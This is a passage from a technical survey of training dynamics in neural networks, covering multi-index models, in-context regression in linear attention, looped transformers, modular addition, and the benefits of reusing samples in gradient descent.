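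The theorem also shows that a constant step size slows the smaller leaps. The largest leap, D, requires a step size of order d^(−D/2). Escaping a saddle of leap l takes a flow time of order d^((l−2)/2), so at this step size it takes about d^((l+D)/2−1) steps. With D = 4 and d = 100, a leap of 2 takes about 10,000 steps, although on its own it would need only about 100. If the leaps get larger during training, adjusting the step size for each one reduces its count to d^(l−1).

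In a simulation with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together at a constant step size of 0.4/d. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss fell in separate drops as the network learned the terms in order. Abbe and colleagues read the plateau lengths as consistent with d^(l−1) for a leap of size l, and they leave open why a constant step size works so well.

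The other half of the conjecture, that fewer samples never suffice, is also unproven for SGD. For binary inputs, any method that uses only noisy averages of the label times a function of the input needs on the order of d^Leap such averages. This bound does not cover online SGD, which uses single samples.

### When the network also learns the link function

Bietti and colleagues analyse the flow for every Gaussian multi-index target, but they idealise the learner. It maintains an estimate of the hidden subspace and always uses the link function that fits best given that estimate. With this learner, the loss has no bad local minima. At every saddle, the estimate fully captures some directions in the hidden subspace and misses the rest entirely. The flow visits a sequence of these saddles before it reaches the global minimum.

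They find that escaping a saddle takes a flow time of order d^(s−1), where s is a version of the leap that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. This is longer than in the earlier analysis, which assumed a known link function. A target with one hidden direction shows why. If the target is hₖ and the overlap is m, the best-fitting link function is mᵏhₖ, and half the mean squared error is ½(1 − m^(2k)). The overlap therefore grows at a rate of about km^(2k−1) instead of kmᵏ⁻¹. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, the escape takes a time of about 8 million instead of 33, because the fitted link function is tiny while the overlap is small.

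However, the flow always succeeds from a generic start. If the learner instead fixes the correct link function from the beginning, the flow ends in a bad local minimum with high probability for some targets with several hidden directions. Knowing the link function did not cause this problem for targets with one hidden direction.

These theorems concern only the flow. The exponent s − 1 happens to match the one in Abbe and colleagues' count of SGD steps, but here it applies to flow time. For finite data, Bietti and colleagues give only an informal estimate that about dˢ samples make the gradients accurate enough early in training.

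### The subspace and the directions inside it

Finding the subspace is sometimes easier than finding the individual directions. Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, study targets of the form

f\*(x) = Σ g(θⱼ\*·x), summed over P perpendicular directions θⱼ\*.

If g = h₂, the sum depends only on the length of the projection of x onto the subspace that the directions span. Any other set of perpendicular directions in the same subspace would give the same target, so no algorithm can recover the original ones. Adding a term of higher degree removes this ambiguity.

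Take g = h₂ + h₄ and one neuron of unit length, trained on the correlation loss. Let qⱼ be its squared overlap with direction j, and let S be the sum of all P squared overlaps. The flow is

dqⱼ/dt = 4qⱼ(1 − S) + 8qⱼ(qⱼ − Σ qᵢ²).

The first term comes from h₂ and multiplies all the qⱼ by the same factor, so it turns the neuron towards the subspace without favouring any direction. The second term comes from h₄ and favours the directions with the largest overlaps.

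At a random start, S is about P/d, and the ratio S/(1 − S) grows at least as fast as exp(4t). With d = 10,000 and P = 100, the neuron has half its squared length in the subspace by t = 1.15. During this stage the overlaps are so small that the h₄ term has little effect. If one squared overlap starts at twice the average, its ratio to the average changes by only about 1%.

Once S is close to 1, the h₂ term vanishes and the largest overlap grows at the expense of the others, slowly at first, until it dominates. With 100 directions, if it starts at qⱼ = 0.02 and the other 99 are equal, it reaches 0.5 after a further time of 8.9. With 1,000 directions and a start at 0.002, this takes 87. In general, if the second term of g has degree r, this stage takes a time of order P^(r/2−1). This time doesn't depend on the dimension d, since the neuron is already in the subspace.

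Ren and Lee call this flow analysis non-rigorous and prove the result for online SGD separately. For a fixed accuracy, about P neurons and dP^(r−1) samples are enough to learn the target, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier estimate s²dT² gives the same sample count if T = P^(r/2−1) and the noise variance s² is of order P. Without the quadratic term, recovering the directions takes about Pd^(r−1) samples. For d = 10,000, P = 100 and r = 4, the counts are 10¹⁰ with the quadratic term and 10¹⁴ without it. The information exponent of g alone does not capture this difference, since it is 2 whether or not g has a term that makes the directions identifiable.

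### Directions that are not perpendicular

Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, study where each neuron ends up when the hidden directions have non-negative pairwise inner products. They consider only the population flow, again on the correlation loss, under which the neurons do not influence one another. If the number of directions is small compared with d, the search takes as long as it does for one direction, whatever the angles between the directions.

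After the search, the angles between the hidden directions affect where the neurons converge. If the directions are perpendicular, each neuron converges to the direction nearest to it at the start. That direction is random, so about P log P neurons are enough to find all P directions with high probability.

If every pair of directions has the same inner product β, a neuron can instead get stuck at their average. Şimşek and colleagues prove that the average changes from a saddle to a minimum of the loss at a threshold of the form c/(c + P). For g = hₖ with k ≥ 3, one can find c with a short calculation. At the average, the neuron has the same overlap u with every direction, and Pu² = 1 + (P − 1)β. Moving a small distance away from the average, within the subspace, lowers the loss if

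(k − 1)(1 − β) > 1 + (P − 1)β.

Solving for β gives the threshold (k − 2)/(k − 2 + P), so c = k − 2. The directions have to be closer to perpendicular when there are more of them. For k = 4, the threshold is 0.17 with 10 directions and 0.02 with 100.

In simulations above the threshold, the flow got stuck at the average. Adding neurons that don't interact can't fix this, because each is attracted to the same point. The squared error makes neurons interact, but it has its own bad minima. Şimşek and colleagues cite numerical work by Safran and Shamir in which gradient flow on ReLU networks failed when teacher and student both had six or more neurons.

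### From abrupt steps to a smooth power law

Suppose the hidden directions are perpendicular but differ in strength, so that the target is Σ j^(−γ)h₃(θⱼ\*·x) with γ > ½. If each direction has its own neuron with output weight 1 and the directions do not interfere, the overlap with direction j follows the single-direction equation, slowed by a factor of j^γ. For d = 10,000 and γ = 1, direction j therefore reaches an overlap of 0.5 at about t = 33j.

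By time t, the network has learned about (t/33)^(1/γ) directions. The loss that remains is the sum of j^(−2γ) over the others, which for large t is proportional to

t^(−(2 − 1/γ)).

With γ = 1, the loss falls as 1/t. The first direction accounts for 61% of the initial loss and the second for 39% of what is left, so the early drops are easy to see. The hundredth removes only 1% of the remaining loss. Its overlap also takes a time of about 100 to rise from 0.5 to 0.99, and about three more directions pass 0.5 during that time. Late in training, the drops therefore merge and the loss curve looks smooth.

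*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* reports that two more detailed studies of such sums show the same pattern of sharp early drops followed by a power law: *Emergence and Scaling Laws in SGD Learning of Shallow Neural Networks* by Ren, Nichani, Wu and Lee, and *Learning Quadratic Neural Networks in High Dimensions* by Ben Arous, Erdogdu, Vural and Wu. In linear regression, scaling laws also come from adding up contributions learned at different speeds, but each contribution decays exponentially from the start rather than after a plateau.

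Weak directions increase the number of samples SGD needs by a larger factor than they increase the flow's learning time. By the estimate s²dT², SGD needs about 10,000 times as many samples to learn the hundredth direction in the example as to learn the first, while the flow takes only 100 times as long.

### Frequent and rare classes

In multiclass logistic regression, the classes play the role of the directions. Let there be K classes with perpendicular means of length one, and let class i have frequency πᵢ proportional to i^(−α). Without noise within the classes, the probability p that the model assigns to the correct label for class i obeys

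dp/dt = (K/(K − 1)) · πᵢ p(1 − p)²

under the flow, starting from p = 1/K. The flow therefore learns class i at a time of about log(K)/πᵢ. With K = 2,048 and α = 2, p reaches one half at t = 14 for the most frequent class, at about 1,400 for the tenth and at about 140,000 for the hundredth.

For α > 1, the loss first stays near log K, then falls as t^(−(1 − 1/α)), and finally falls as K/t once the flow has learned every class. The loss has no sharp drops, unlike in the sum of single-index models. When p is close to 1, the error 1 − p shrinks only like 1/(πᵢt), so even the most frequent class improves gradually.

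With noise of scale σ within the classes, the proof covers the flow only up to a time of order 1/σ. For the proof to guarantee that the flow learns the hundredth class in the example, σ would have to be of order 10⁻⁵. In simulations with noise, the loss follows the noiseless curve at first and then falls more slowly. The theory does not predict when this slowdown begins.

Online SGD obeys the same law up to the same time limit if the step size η is small enough for the whole run. The flow time after n samples is t = ηn. For α = 2, halving the final loss takes four times the flow time. If the discretisation error determines the step size, the theorem requires steps 32 times smaller, and so 128 times as many samples. Projecting the inputs onto the means of the m most frequent classes replaces d by m in the condition on the gradient noise, but adds a term of order m^(−(α−1))·log K to the loss.

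### One hidden direction per layer

*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* places the hidden directions in different layers of a deep network. With two layers, the input is a d × d table of Gaussian numbers. The first layer takes the inner product of every column with the same hidden vector θ₁\* and applies a function φ to each result. The second layer takes the inner product of the resulting d numbers with another hidden vector θ₂\* and applies φ again. With K layers (K no longer counts classes), the input has dᴷ entries and there are K hidden vectors to find.

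The function φ has information exponent 1, so a single layer would be easy to learn. But the signal for each layer has to pass through all the others. If mⱼ is the overlap in layer j, the leading part of the flow is

dmⱼ/dt = λ(1 − mⱼ²) · (product of the other K − 1 overlaps),

where λ is a constant that depends on φ and K. Early in training, these are the equations for a product of K inputs with no lower-degree terms. All the layers have to improve together, and no layer provides a first step for the rest.

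The theorem about the flow uses a simplified loss, the correlation between the target and a linear learner. If all overlaps start positive and of order at least 1/√d, the flow reaches constant overlap in every layer within a time of order log d for K = 2 and d^(K/2−1) for K ≥ 3. A random start meets this condition with a probability that does not shrink with d. A separate theorem covers online SGD that trains all layers of the nonlinear network at once. From the same kind of start, and with steps of order d^(−K/2) up to logarithmic factors, SGD needs about d^(K−1) samples. The hidden vectors must be spread out over many coordinates.

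The SGD theorem also uses the correlation between the outputs as its objective. For K > 2, the squared error would work less well because it includes the mean square of the learner's output, which varies slightly with the weights. Early in training, the gradient of this term is of order d^(−1/2), while the useful gradient is of order d^(−(K−1)/2). For three layers and d = 10,000, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. The same term trapped the ReLU neuron trained on inputs with unequal variances.

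### Fine-tuning to learn one new feature

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) models fine-tuning, the further training of a network on a new task, as learning one missing hidden direction. The target is a sum of M + 1 ReLU neurons with perpendicular unit weight vectors. Earlier training has found M of these vectors, and one further neuron starts in a random direction with a very small weight vector.

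The output weights adapt infinitely faster than the first layer, as in Bietti and colleagues' learner. Each first-layer vector then keeps a constant length and turns at a speed inversely proportional to its squared length. In the limit of a vanishingly small new neuron, only that neuron turns, not the M old ones.

For the population flow, Boursier and Flammarion prove that if M is large enough and d is at least a constant times M², the new neuron converges to the missing direction with high probability. Its overlap with that direction is at least 1 − exp(−c(t − CM)) for t ≥ CM. The delay of order M arises because the old neurons partly compensate for the missing direction by changing their output weights. This leaves little error for the new neuron to correct, so its output weight and the speed at which it turns are both only of order 1/M.

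The loss also has bad local minima, and the condition on d keeps the initialization away from them. A random unit vector has a component of length about √(M/d) in the subspace spanned by the old directions. The proof requires this length to be at most of order 1/√M, so d must be at least of order M².

A second theorem, which like the first does not cover SGD, gives the same guarantee for gradient flow on a fixed training set. It needs only order d samples, however many features the network has already learned, while learning all M + 1 vectors from scratch would take at least order Md samples.

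In experiments with M = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 samples, Boursier and Flammarion compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all layers at the same rate. Both brought the training loss close to zero, but ordinary fine-tuning altered the old features and did much worse on new data. Training the output layer faster left those features almost intact, though it took more passes through the data.

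## In-context regression and modular addition

To learn an index model, a network has to find hidden directions in its input. In the next two tasks, it must instead learn a procedure, either for fitting a regression to examples in its input or for adding two numbers modulo p. In both cases, the population flow is simple enough to show which procedure the network learns, and one can identify that procedure from the weights.

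### A regression problem in every prompt

In-context learning means that a trained model learns a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) studies prompts that each contain a regression problem. A prompt has N labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ and an unlabelled query x_q, and the model must predict w·x_q. Each prompt has its own w, with d independent standard Gaussian entries. The inputs are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Λ in all prompts. Each prompt is one sample, so online SGD would draw a new regression problem at every step.

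The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax. If E is the matrix with columns (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (x_q, 0), the layer computes

E + (1/N)·W_PV E Eᵀ W_KQ E,

and its prediction ŷ is the bottom right entry. W_KQ is the product of the usual key and query matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. W_PV likewise merges the value and projection matrices, which determine what the tokens pass on. From the initialisation that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use, the flow changes only a d × d block U of W_KQ and a single entry v of W_PV. The prediction is then

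ŷ = v·bᵀUx_q, with b = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

and the population loss ½E[(ŷ − w·x_q)²] works out as

L = ½v²·tr(ΓΛUΛUᵀ) − v·tr(Λ²Uᵀ) + ½tr(Λ), with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N)·I.

Like the loss of a deep linear network, it isn't convex, and it has a saddle where v and U are both zero.

### Convergence and the learned rule

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett start v at a small positive number σ and U at σ times a random positive semidefinite matrix whose squared entries sum to one. They prove that the flow converges to a global minimum if σ²‖Γ‖√d < 2. The flow keeps v² equal to the sum of the squared entries of U, because their difference starts at zero and stays constant. The condition on σ puts the initial loss below ½tr(Λ), the loss of any model with v = 0. Since the flow never increases the loss, v stays away from zero. A Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality then gives convergence.

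If Λ is the identity and U starts as a multiple of it, one can solve the flow by hand. The prediction is c·(b·x_q) for a single number c, which obeys

dc/dt = 2√d·c(1 − c/c\*), with c\* = N/(N + d + 1).

For d = 20, N = 40 and σ = 0.01, c reaches a tenth of its limit at t = 0.9 and nine tenths at t = 1.4. About 80% of the total drop in the loss occurs between these two times.

For general Λ, the flow ends at vU = Γ⁻¹. On a new prompt with M examples, the trained model therefore predicts

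ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The sum is what one step of gradient descent from zero would give on the prompt's regression problem, and Γ⁻¹ corrects for the unequal variances of the inputs. When training and test prompts are both long, Γ is close to Λ and the prediction is close to w·x_q. If the labels are noisy or nonlinear in x, the prediction approaches that of the best linear predictor.

Training on short prompts causes an error that longer test prompts cannot remove. With d = 20, N = 40 and Λ = I, c\* is 0.66, so the predictions are 34% too small even on an infinitely long test prompt. In general, the squared error has a term of order 1/M and a term of order 1/N², and longer test prompts reduce only the first.

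The theorem covers only the population flow. Online SGD with a constant step size would also have a noise floor here, even though the labels have no noise. Even at the global minimum, the model makes errors on individual prompts, so the gradient on a single prompt isn't zero.

### When the input covariance changes

The weights store the matrix Γ⁻¹, so it fits only the covariance used in training. Doubling every input in the examples quadruples the variances and makes the model's estimate of w four times too large. Least squares would be unaffected, because it estimates the covariance from the prompt.

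Training on varied covariances doesn't fix this. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett let Λ be diagonal, with entries λ drawn anew for each prompt from an exponential distribution with mean one. The flow again reaches a global minimum, but with long prompts the average prediction is only a third of the correct one. The model has to multiply each coordinate by a fixed number u, although the correct factor is 1/λ. The expected error E[λ(uλ − 1)²] is smallest at u = E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3. A third of the initial loss remains, however long the prompts are.

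Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also trained larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on prompts with d = 20 and N between 40 and 100. After training on a fixed covariance, these networks still worked on random covariances of moderate size but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on random covariances helped, though at nine times the variance the networks still did worse than least squares. The error also rose sharply when test prompts were longer than training prompts, possibly because the position encodings for the extra examples had never been trained. These experiments used ordinary discrete training, but on a different architecture, so they don't test how closely SGD follows the flow.

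### Abrupt and stepwise loss curves

The shape of the loss curve depends on whether the model merges the key and query matrices. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) compare the two versions in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. The merged model has two sets of fixed points. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), its loss drops as the model escapes the set near zero and moves to the other set. In the solved example above, this is the rise of c from near zero to c\*.

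With separate matrices, Zhang, Singh and colleagues find exponentially many fixed points and a loss that falls in steps as the flow moves from saddle to saddle. A short calculation shows why. Suppose each attention head has one key vector, one query vector and one output weight, and that all three start at the same small size s along one principal direction of the inputs, with variance λ. The head's contribution is the product of the three, so early in training they grow like the weights for the target x₁x₂x₃, but at a speed that depends on λ:

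ds/dt ≈ λ²s².

Starting from s = 0.01, the head takes a time of about 100 if λ = 1, 400 if λ = ½ and 1,600 if λ = ¼. The model therefore learns the directions one at a time, and those it has learned so far can be any subset of them. In the merged model, which multiplies only two factors, the escape time is logarithmic in 1/σ. Its directions also share the factor v, so they all grow faster as v grows.

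The steps also depend on the initialisation and the optimiser. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the key and query matrices start as small multiples of the identity. The flow then keeps their principal directions fixed and changes only the strength of each. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) replaces gradient flow with a continuous-time version of Muon, an optimiser that equalises the singular values of each update, and finds that all heads learn at the same time.

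The equations for softmax attention need approximations. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) drops higher-order terms to follow the flow on several regression tasks at once. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) uses an approximate loss and finds three phases. In the first, the attention weights grow exponentially but are still so small that the loss hardly falls.

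### Choosing an estimator from the data

In regression, the same rule works for every prompt. *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning* (Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the best rule varies. Each prompt contains n numbers drawn from either a Gaussian or a uniform distribution with variance one and an unknown centre. The model must estimate the centre without being told which distribution was used. For Gaussian data, the average is best, with a squared error of 1/n. For uniform data, the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers is much better, with a squared error of 0.0006 when n = 100, compared with 0.01 for the average.

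On single numbers, a softmax attention head computes

h(λ) = Σ xᵢ exp(λxᵢ) / Σ exp(λxᵢ),

which is the average for λ = 0 and approaches the largest number as λ grows. The mean of h(λ) and h(−λ) can therefore turn from the average into the midpoint. The model has two such estimators and a gate that weighs them, using at least three further heads with fixed random λ to recognise the distribution.

The flow first trains the gate with the estimators fixed, then the estimators with the gate fixed. Eppert and colleagues assume that the centres vary little between prompts and that the gate's weights start small. They prove that with slightly more than n^(1+ε) training prompts, the error is close to 1/n on Gaussian data and at most of order n^(−2+ε) on uniform data. This flow uses the empirical loss, so the theorem covers finite data but not finite steps. In experiments that trained both parts together,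 the two estimators specialised in the same way.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layer several times. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Gatmiry and colleagues that linear looped models learn several steps of gradient descent for in-context regression. The paper's own task is different: deciding which vertices of a graph are connected. The input is a matrix P that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbours. The powers of P approach a matrix Π whose entries are non-zero exactly for connected pairs of vertices.

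Each loop multiplies three copies of the current matrix, with trainable weights in between, and rescales the rows. The proof assumes that relabelling the vertices doesn't change the distribution of training graphs, and that both weight matrices start as positive combinations of J and I − J, where J is the matrix that averages over all vertices. The flow preserves this form, and the output after t loops depends on the weights only through one ratio γ:

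J + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − J).

Let q be the power of γ at the training depth of K loops. The loss is then ½(δq² + κ(1 − q)²), where δ is the expected squared distance between P^(3^K) and Π, and κ is the expected number of connected components beyond the first. The flow converges exponentially to q = κ/(κ + δ).

Unless δ = 0, q is below one, so adding loops eventually makes the output worse. With κ = 1, δ = 0.1 and K = 3, the factor in front of the graph term is 0.91 after three loops, 0.41 after five and 0.0003 after seven, when the output is close to J, which connects every vertex to every other. Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on paths of four vertices. It solved paths of 16 vertices with six loops but failed with fewer or more.

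Yang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with a small constant step size reaches the same limit. Their result is for the exact population gradient, so it doesn't cover gradient noise.

Convergence within an assumed form of the weights doesn't mean that training the full matrices would find that form. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, study a model that must recall which word followed a trigger word earlier in the sentence. They fix the form of the attention matrix, leaving one number to train per trigger word, and prove that gradient descent with normalised gradients then brings the population loss to zero exponentially fast. But they construct a case in which ordinary gradient descent on the whole attention matrix, starting from zero, converges to a direction whose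 cosine with the assumed form is only 0.58.

### Addition modulo p

In the second task, the network receives two integers x and y between 0 and p − 1, where p is an odd prime, and must output the remainder of x + y after division by p. There are only p² possible inputs, or 529 for p = 23. If the training set contains all of them, the training loss is the population loss for uniformly random pairs. Sampling uniformly from this set with replacement is then online SGD, even though pairs recur.

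He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse a two-layer network with cross-entropy loss. Neuron m has p input weights θₘ and p output weights ξₘ, and the score for answer j is

f(x, y)[j] = Σₘ ξₘ[j]·(θₘ[x] + θₘ[y])².

Any list of p weights is a constant plus a sum of (p − 1)/2 cosine waves of different frequencies. After training, however, each neuron has just one:

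θ[j] = α·cos(ωj + φ) and ξ[j] = β·cos(ωj + ψ), with ψ = 2φ,

where ω is 2π/p times a whole number. This solves the task because the square contains the term cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ). Multiplying it by the output wave gives, among other terms, cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is largest at the correct answer j = x + y. The other terms depend on φ, and nearly all of them cancel when many neurons have evenly spread phases. If all frequencies are equally represented, the remaining errors are two false peaks at j = 2x and j = 2y, each half as high as the correct one. Once the weights are large enough, the softmax suppresses them.

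### How the flow aligns the phases

He and colleagues derive this structure from the flow at small weights. Early in training, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. The loss is then approximately linear in f, so each neuron evolves independently. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the frequencies within a neuron don't interact either. Apart from a constant, a neuron contributes

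−(p²/2) Σ α²β·cos(D), with D = 2φ − ψ,

to the loss, where the sum runs over its frequencies. For each frequency, the flow therefore obeys

dα/dt = 2pαβ·cos(D), dβ/dt = pα²·cos(D), dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β)·sin(D).

Under the last equation, the phase difference D goes to zero from every starting value except π. If D starts above π/2, the wave shrinks until D falls below π/2, and then grows.

The product α²β·sin(D) stays constant, so the phases align as α²β grows. Suppose α and β start equal and D starts at π/2. By the time sin(D) has fallen to 0.01, α²β has grown a hundredfold, but β has grown by a factor of only 3.7. If the initial weights are small enough, the phases therefore align while the weights are still small and the approximation holds.

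### Why one frequency wins

At a random start, every neuron contains all the frequencies. A wave grows faster the larger it is, so a small lead widens quickly. Suppose two frequencies both start with α = β = s, one with D = 0 and the other with D = π/2. According to the equations, the first would become infinite at time 0.62/(ps) and the second at 0.75/(ps). When the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown less than fourfold.

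He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. For equal initial sizes, they prove that the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment dominates with high probability after a time of order log(p)/(ps). Initial size also matters because the escape time is inversely proportional to it. In the example, the frequency that starts at D = π/2 would dominate if its α and β were more than about 21% larger.

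The theorems cover only the early stage of the flow and don't extend to the point where the network solves the task. A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it while the weights stay within a constant factor of their initial size. In very wide networks with uniformly random initial phases, the phases remain uniform, as the cancellation requires. He and colleagues prove nothing about finite steps or gradient noise.

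They compare the theory with training only by experiment, using p = 23 and 512 neurons. When the neurons had squared activations and each started with a single frequency, they kept their frequencies throughout training by SGD with a step size of 10⁻⁴. However, squared activations often make training unstable, because neurons with well-aligned phases grow so much faster than the rest that a few of them dominate the output. The same effect lets one frequency outgrow the others within a neuron.

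The main experiments therefore used ReLU, ordinary random initialisation and the AdamW optimiser, none of which the main theorems cover. Every neuron still ended up with one dominant frequency and ψ = 2φ, and all 11 frequencies appeared. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value or the square after training left accuracy at 100%, but replacing it with the cube reduced accuracy to about 4%, roughly chance level. The linear part of ReLU cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, leaving only the absolute value. This explains why a theory for squared activations predicts the features of a ReLU network, although the match is not exact. ReLU neurons that start with one frequency also develop weak waves at multiples of it. He and colleagues prove that the gradient towards the r-th multiple is smaller by a factor of order r².

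## Training that reuses the same samples

When training reuses a sample, that sample's gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. Linear regression shows how large the bias is. Let r = θ·x − y be the error on one sample. A gradient step of size η = c/d on that sample changes its error to (1 − η‖x‖²)r ≈ (1 − c)r, because ‖x‖² ≈ d. On a fresh input x′, the prediction changes by only ηr(x·x′), or about cr/√d. With c = ½ and d = 10,000, the step halves the error on the old sample but changes the prediction on a new one by about 0.5% of r. A second gradient on the old sample is then half as long as the first, although the population gradient has hardly changed.

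In a nonlinear model, the second gradient can contain information about the hidden direction that the first lacks, whereas in linear regression it is only a smaller multiple of the first.

### Two steps on one sample

Take a single-index target y = g(v) with v = θ\*·x, and one neuron σ(u) with u = θ·x, trained on the correlation loss 1 − yσ(u). The first step adds ηyσ′(u)x to θ. When the same sample comes up again, the neuron's input is no longer u but about

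u + c·yσ′(u), with c = ηd.

The step has stored the label in the weights, and the sample reads it back. The second step adds η times yσ′(u + cyσ′(u))·x, and a Taylor expansion of the factor in front of x gives

yσ′(u) + c·y²σ′(u)σ″(u) + ½c²·y³σ′(u)²σ‴(u) + …

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The others contain powers of the label, which may correlate with v even if the label itself does not.

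If the overlap is zero, u and v are independent, so the average components of the first three terms along θ\* are proportional to E[yv], E[y²v] and E[y³v], respectively. For example, if y = h₃(v), the first two expectations are zero and the third is 54/√6 ≈ 22. If the activation is also h₃, the expansion stops after the third term, and the second gradient has an average component of 81c² along θ\*, which is 0.0081 for c = 0.01. A fresh sample at the typical initial overlap of m = 0.01 gives 3m² = 0.0003.

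The extra signal doesn't depend on the overlap, so the plateau disappears. For a small constant c, each sample adds an amount of order 1/d to the overlap, so order d samples are enough, compared with order d² when every sample is fresh. This requires a step size η of order 1/d. If η is much smaller, c is close to zero, the second gradient is nearly the same as the first, and using each sample twice doesn't help.

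For an even target such as h₄, every power of the label is an even function of v, so none correlates with v. But h₄² has a non-zero degree-two coefficient, which produces a signal proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows exponentially, as in phase retrieval.

### From the calculation to theorems

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved the effect for two steps of gradient descent on one batch of n samples, with n proportional to d. A neuron's input on a given sample changes partly because of the other samples. Each contributes order 1/√d, but there are order d of them, so together they add noise of order one. The sample's own contribution is also of order one, and it is the part that depends on the label. Under conditions on the activation function, two steps achieve weak recovery of every hidden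 direction along which some polynomial of the label has a linear correlation. For single-index polynomials, this covers every target that isn't even. In a simulation with d = 5,000 and 15,000 samples, a ReLU neuron gained a clear overlap with the hidden direction of h₃ at the second step, while training with a fresh batch at every step learned nothing.

The result refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could at best lower the number of samples needed for a target of leap k to d^(k/2). It also showed that if no transformation of the label correlates linearly with any hidden direction, no finite number of steps on order d samples achieves weak recovery. For a sum of two teacher neurons with the same activation, gradient descent learns the average of the two directions, but exchange symmetry prevents it from telling them apart in finitely many steps.

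Two other groups let the number of steps grow with d, which also covers targets that are even polynomials. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) process one sample at a time. They take a trial step, compute the gradient on the same sample at the trial point, and apply that gradient to the original weights. For polynomial targets, weak recovery takes order d samples, or d(log d)² if the target is even. They expect the same mechanism to work when other samples come between the two uses of a sample, as in ordinary training over several passes, but don't prove it.

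In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) use each batch for two steps and follow training until the population loss is small. For any polynomial link function, a sample size of d times a power of log d is enough. Rescaling θ to unit length can cancel the growth of the overlap. With fresh samples, a small enough step size η prevents this. With reused batches, the useful signal may come from a high power of the label, and it then shrinks faster than the rescaling effect as η falls. Lee and colleagues therefore leave η unchanged and, after each pair of steps, move the weights only a small fraction f of the way to their new values. This multiplies the signal by f and the loss from rescaling by f².

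The algorithm is somewhat artificial because it uses randomly chosen polynomial activations and trains the layers one after the other. In an experiment closer to practice, they trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on h₃ with plain gradient descent, making 16,384 passes over a fixed training set. The test error became small once the number of samples was roughly proportional to d. Online SGD on the same network did not reach weak recovery even with order d² samples.

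### The generative exponent

With fresh samples, the information exponent determines how hard a single-index target is to learn. Once training can transform the label, the generative exponent determines this instead. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the conditional mean E[hₖ(v) | y] is not identically zero as a function of the label y. Equivalently, it is the lowest information exponent that any function of the label can have. It is 1 for polynomials that are not even and 2 for even ones, whatever their degree.

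If the generative exponent is k\*, the method of Lee and colleagues needs about d samples for k\* ≤ 2 and d^(k\*−1) for larger k\*. Up to logarithms, this gives:

| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Fresh samples | Samples used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| h₄ | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| t²exp(−t²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d³ |

The last function stays hard because no function of the label correlates with h₂. Each label below the maximum comes from two values of t², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probability of each value is proportional to 1/|t² − 1|, so their contributions to the mean of t² − 1 cancel exactly.

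Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also give evidence that any efficient algorithm needs order d^(k\*/2) samples when k\* ≥ 2. Their evidence is a lower bound for algorithms that use limited-precision averages over the data, with the precision set by the same heuristic as for fresh samples. A spectral method succeeds with that many samples. Exhaustive search over directions needs only order d samples, but it is not efficient. For t²exp(−t²) in dimension 10,000, ignoring constants, the two-step method needs 10¹² samples, the spectral method 10⁸ and exhaustive search 10⁴.

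Transforming labels that take only two values doesn't help, because every function of a label y that is 1 or −1 has the form αy + β. This explains why two targets that Arnaboldi and colleagues study with Gaussian inputs differ in difficulty. When the target is x₁x₂x₃, the squared label correlates with x₁² − 1, and about d log d samples are enough in their simulations. The squared label of sign(x₁x₂x₃) is always 1, and this target remains hard to learn.

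An easier term can still help the network learn a harder one. In simulations, learning h₄(x₁) + sign(x₁x₂x₃) takes about d log d samples for the first direction and about the same number again for the other two. With fresh samples, this target has no easy first step because its two terms have exponents 4 and 3.

### Overfitting in linear regression

Reuse also lets training fit the noise in the labels. Consider flow on the empirical loss for linear regression with n samples and label noise of variance τ². Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance s, an initial error e contributes

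e²·exp(−2st) + τ²(1 − exp(−st))²/(ns)

to the expected squared error at time t. The first term is the error that remains to be learned, and the second is fitted noise. The noise term is largest in directions where the training inputs happen to vary little, and the flow fits those directions last.

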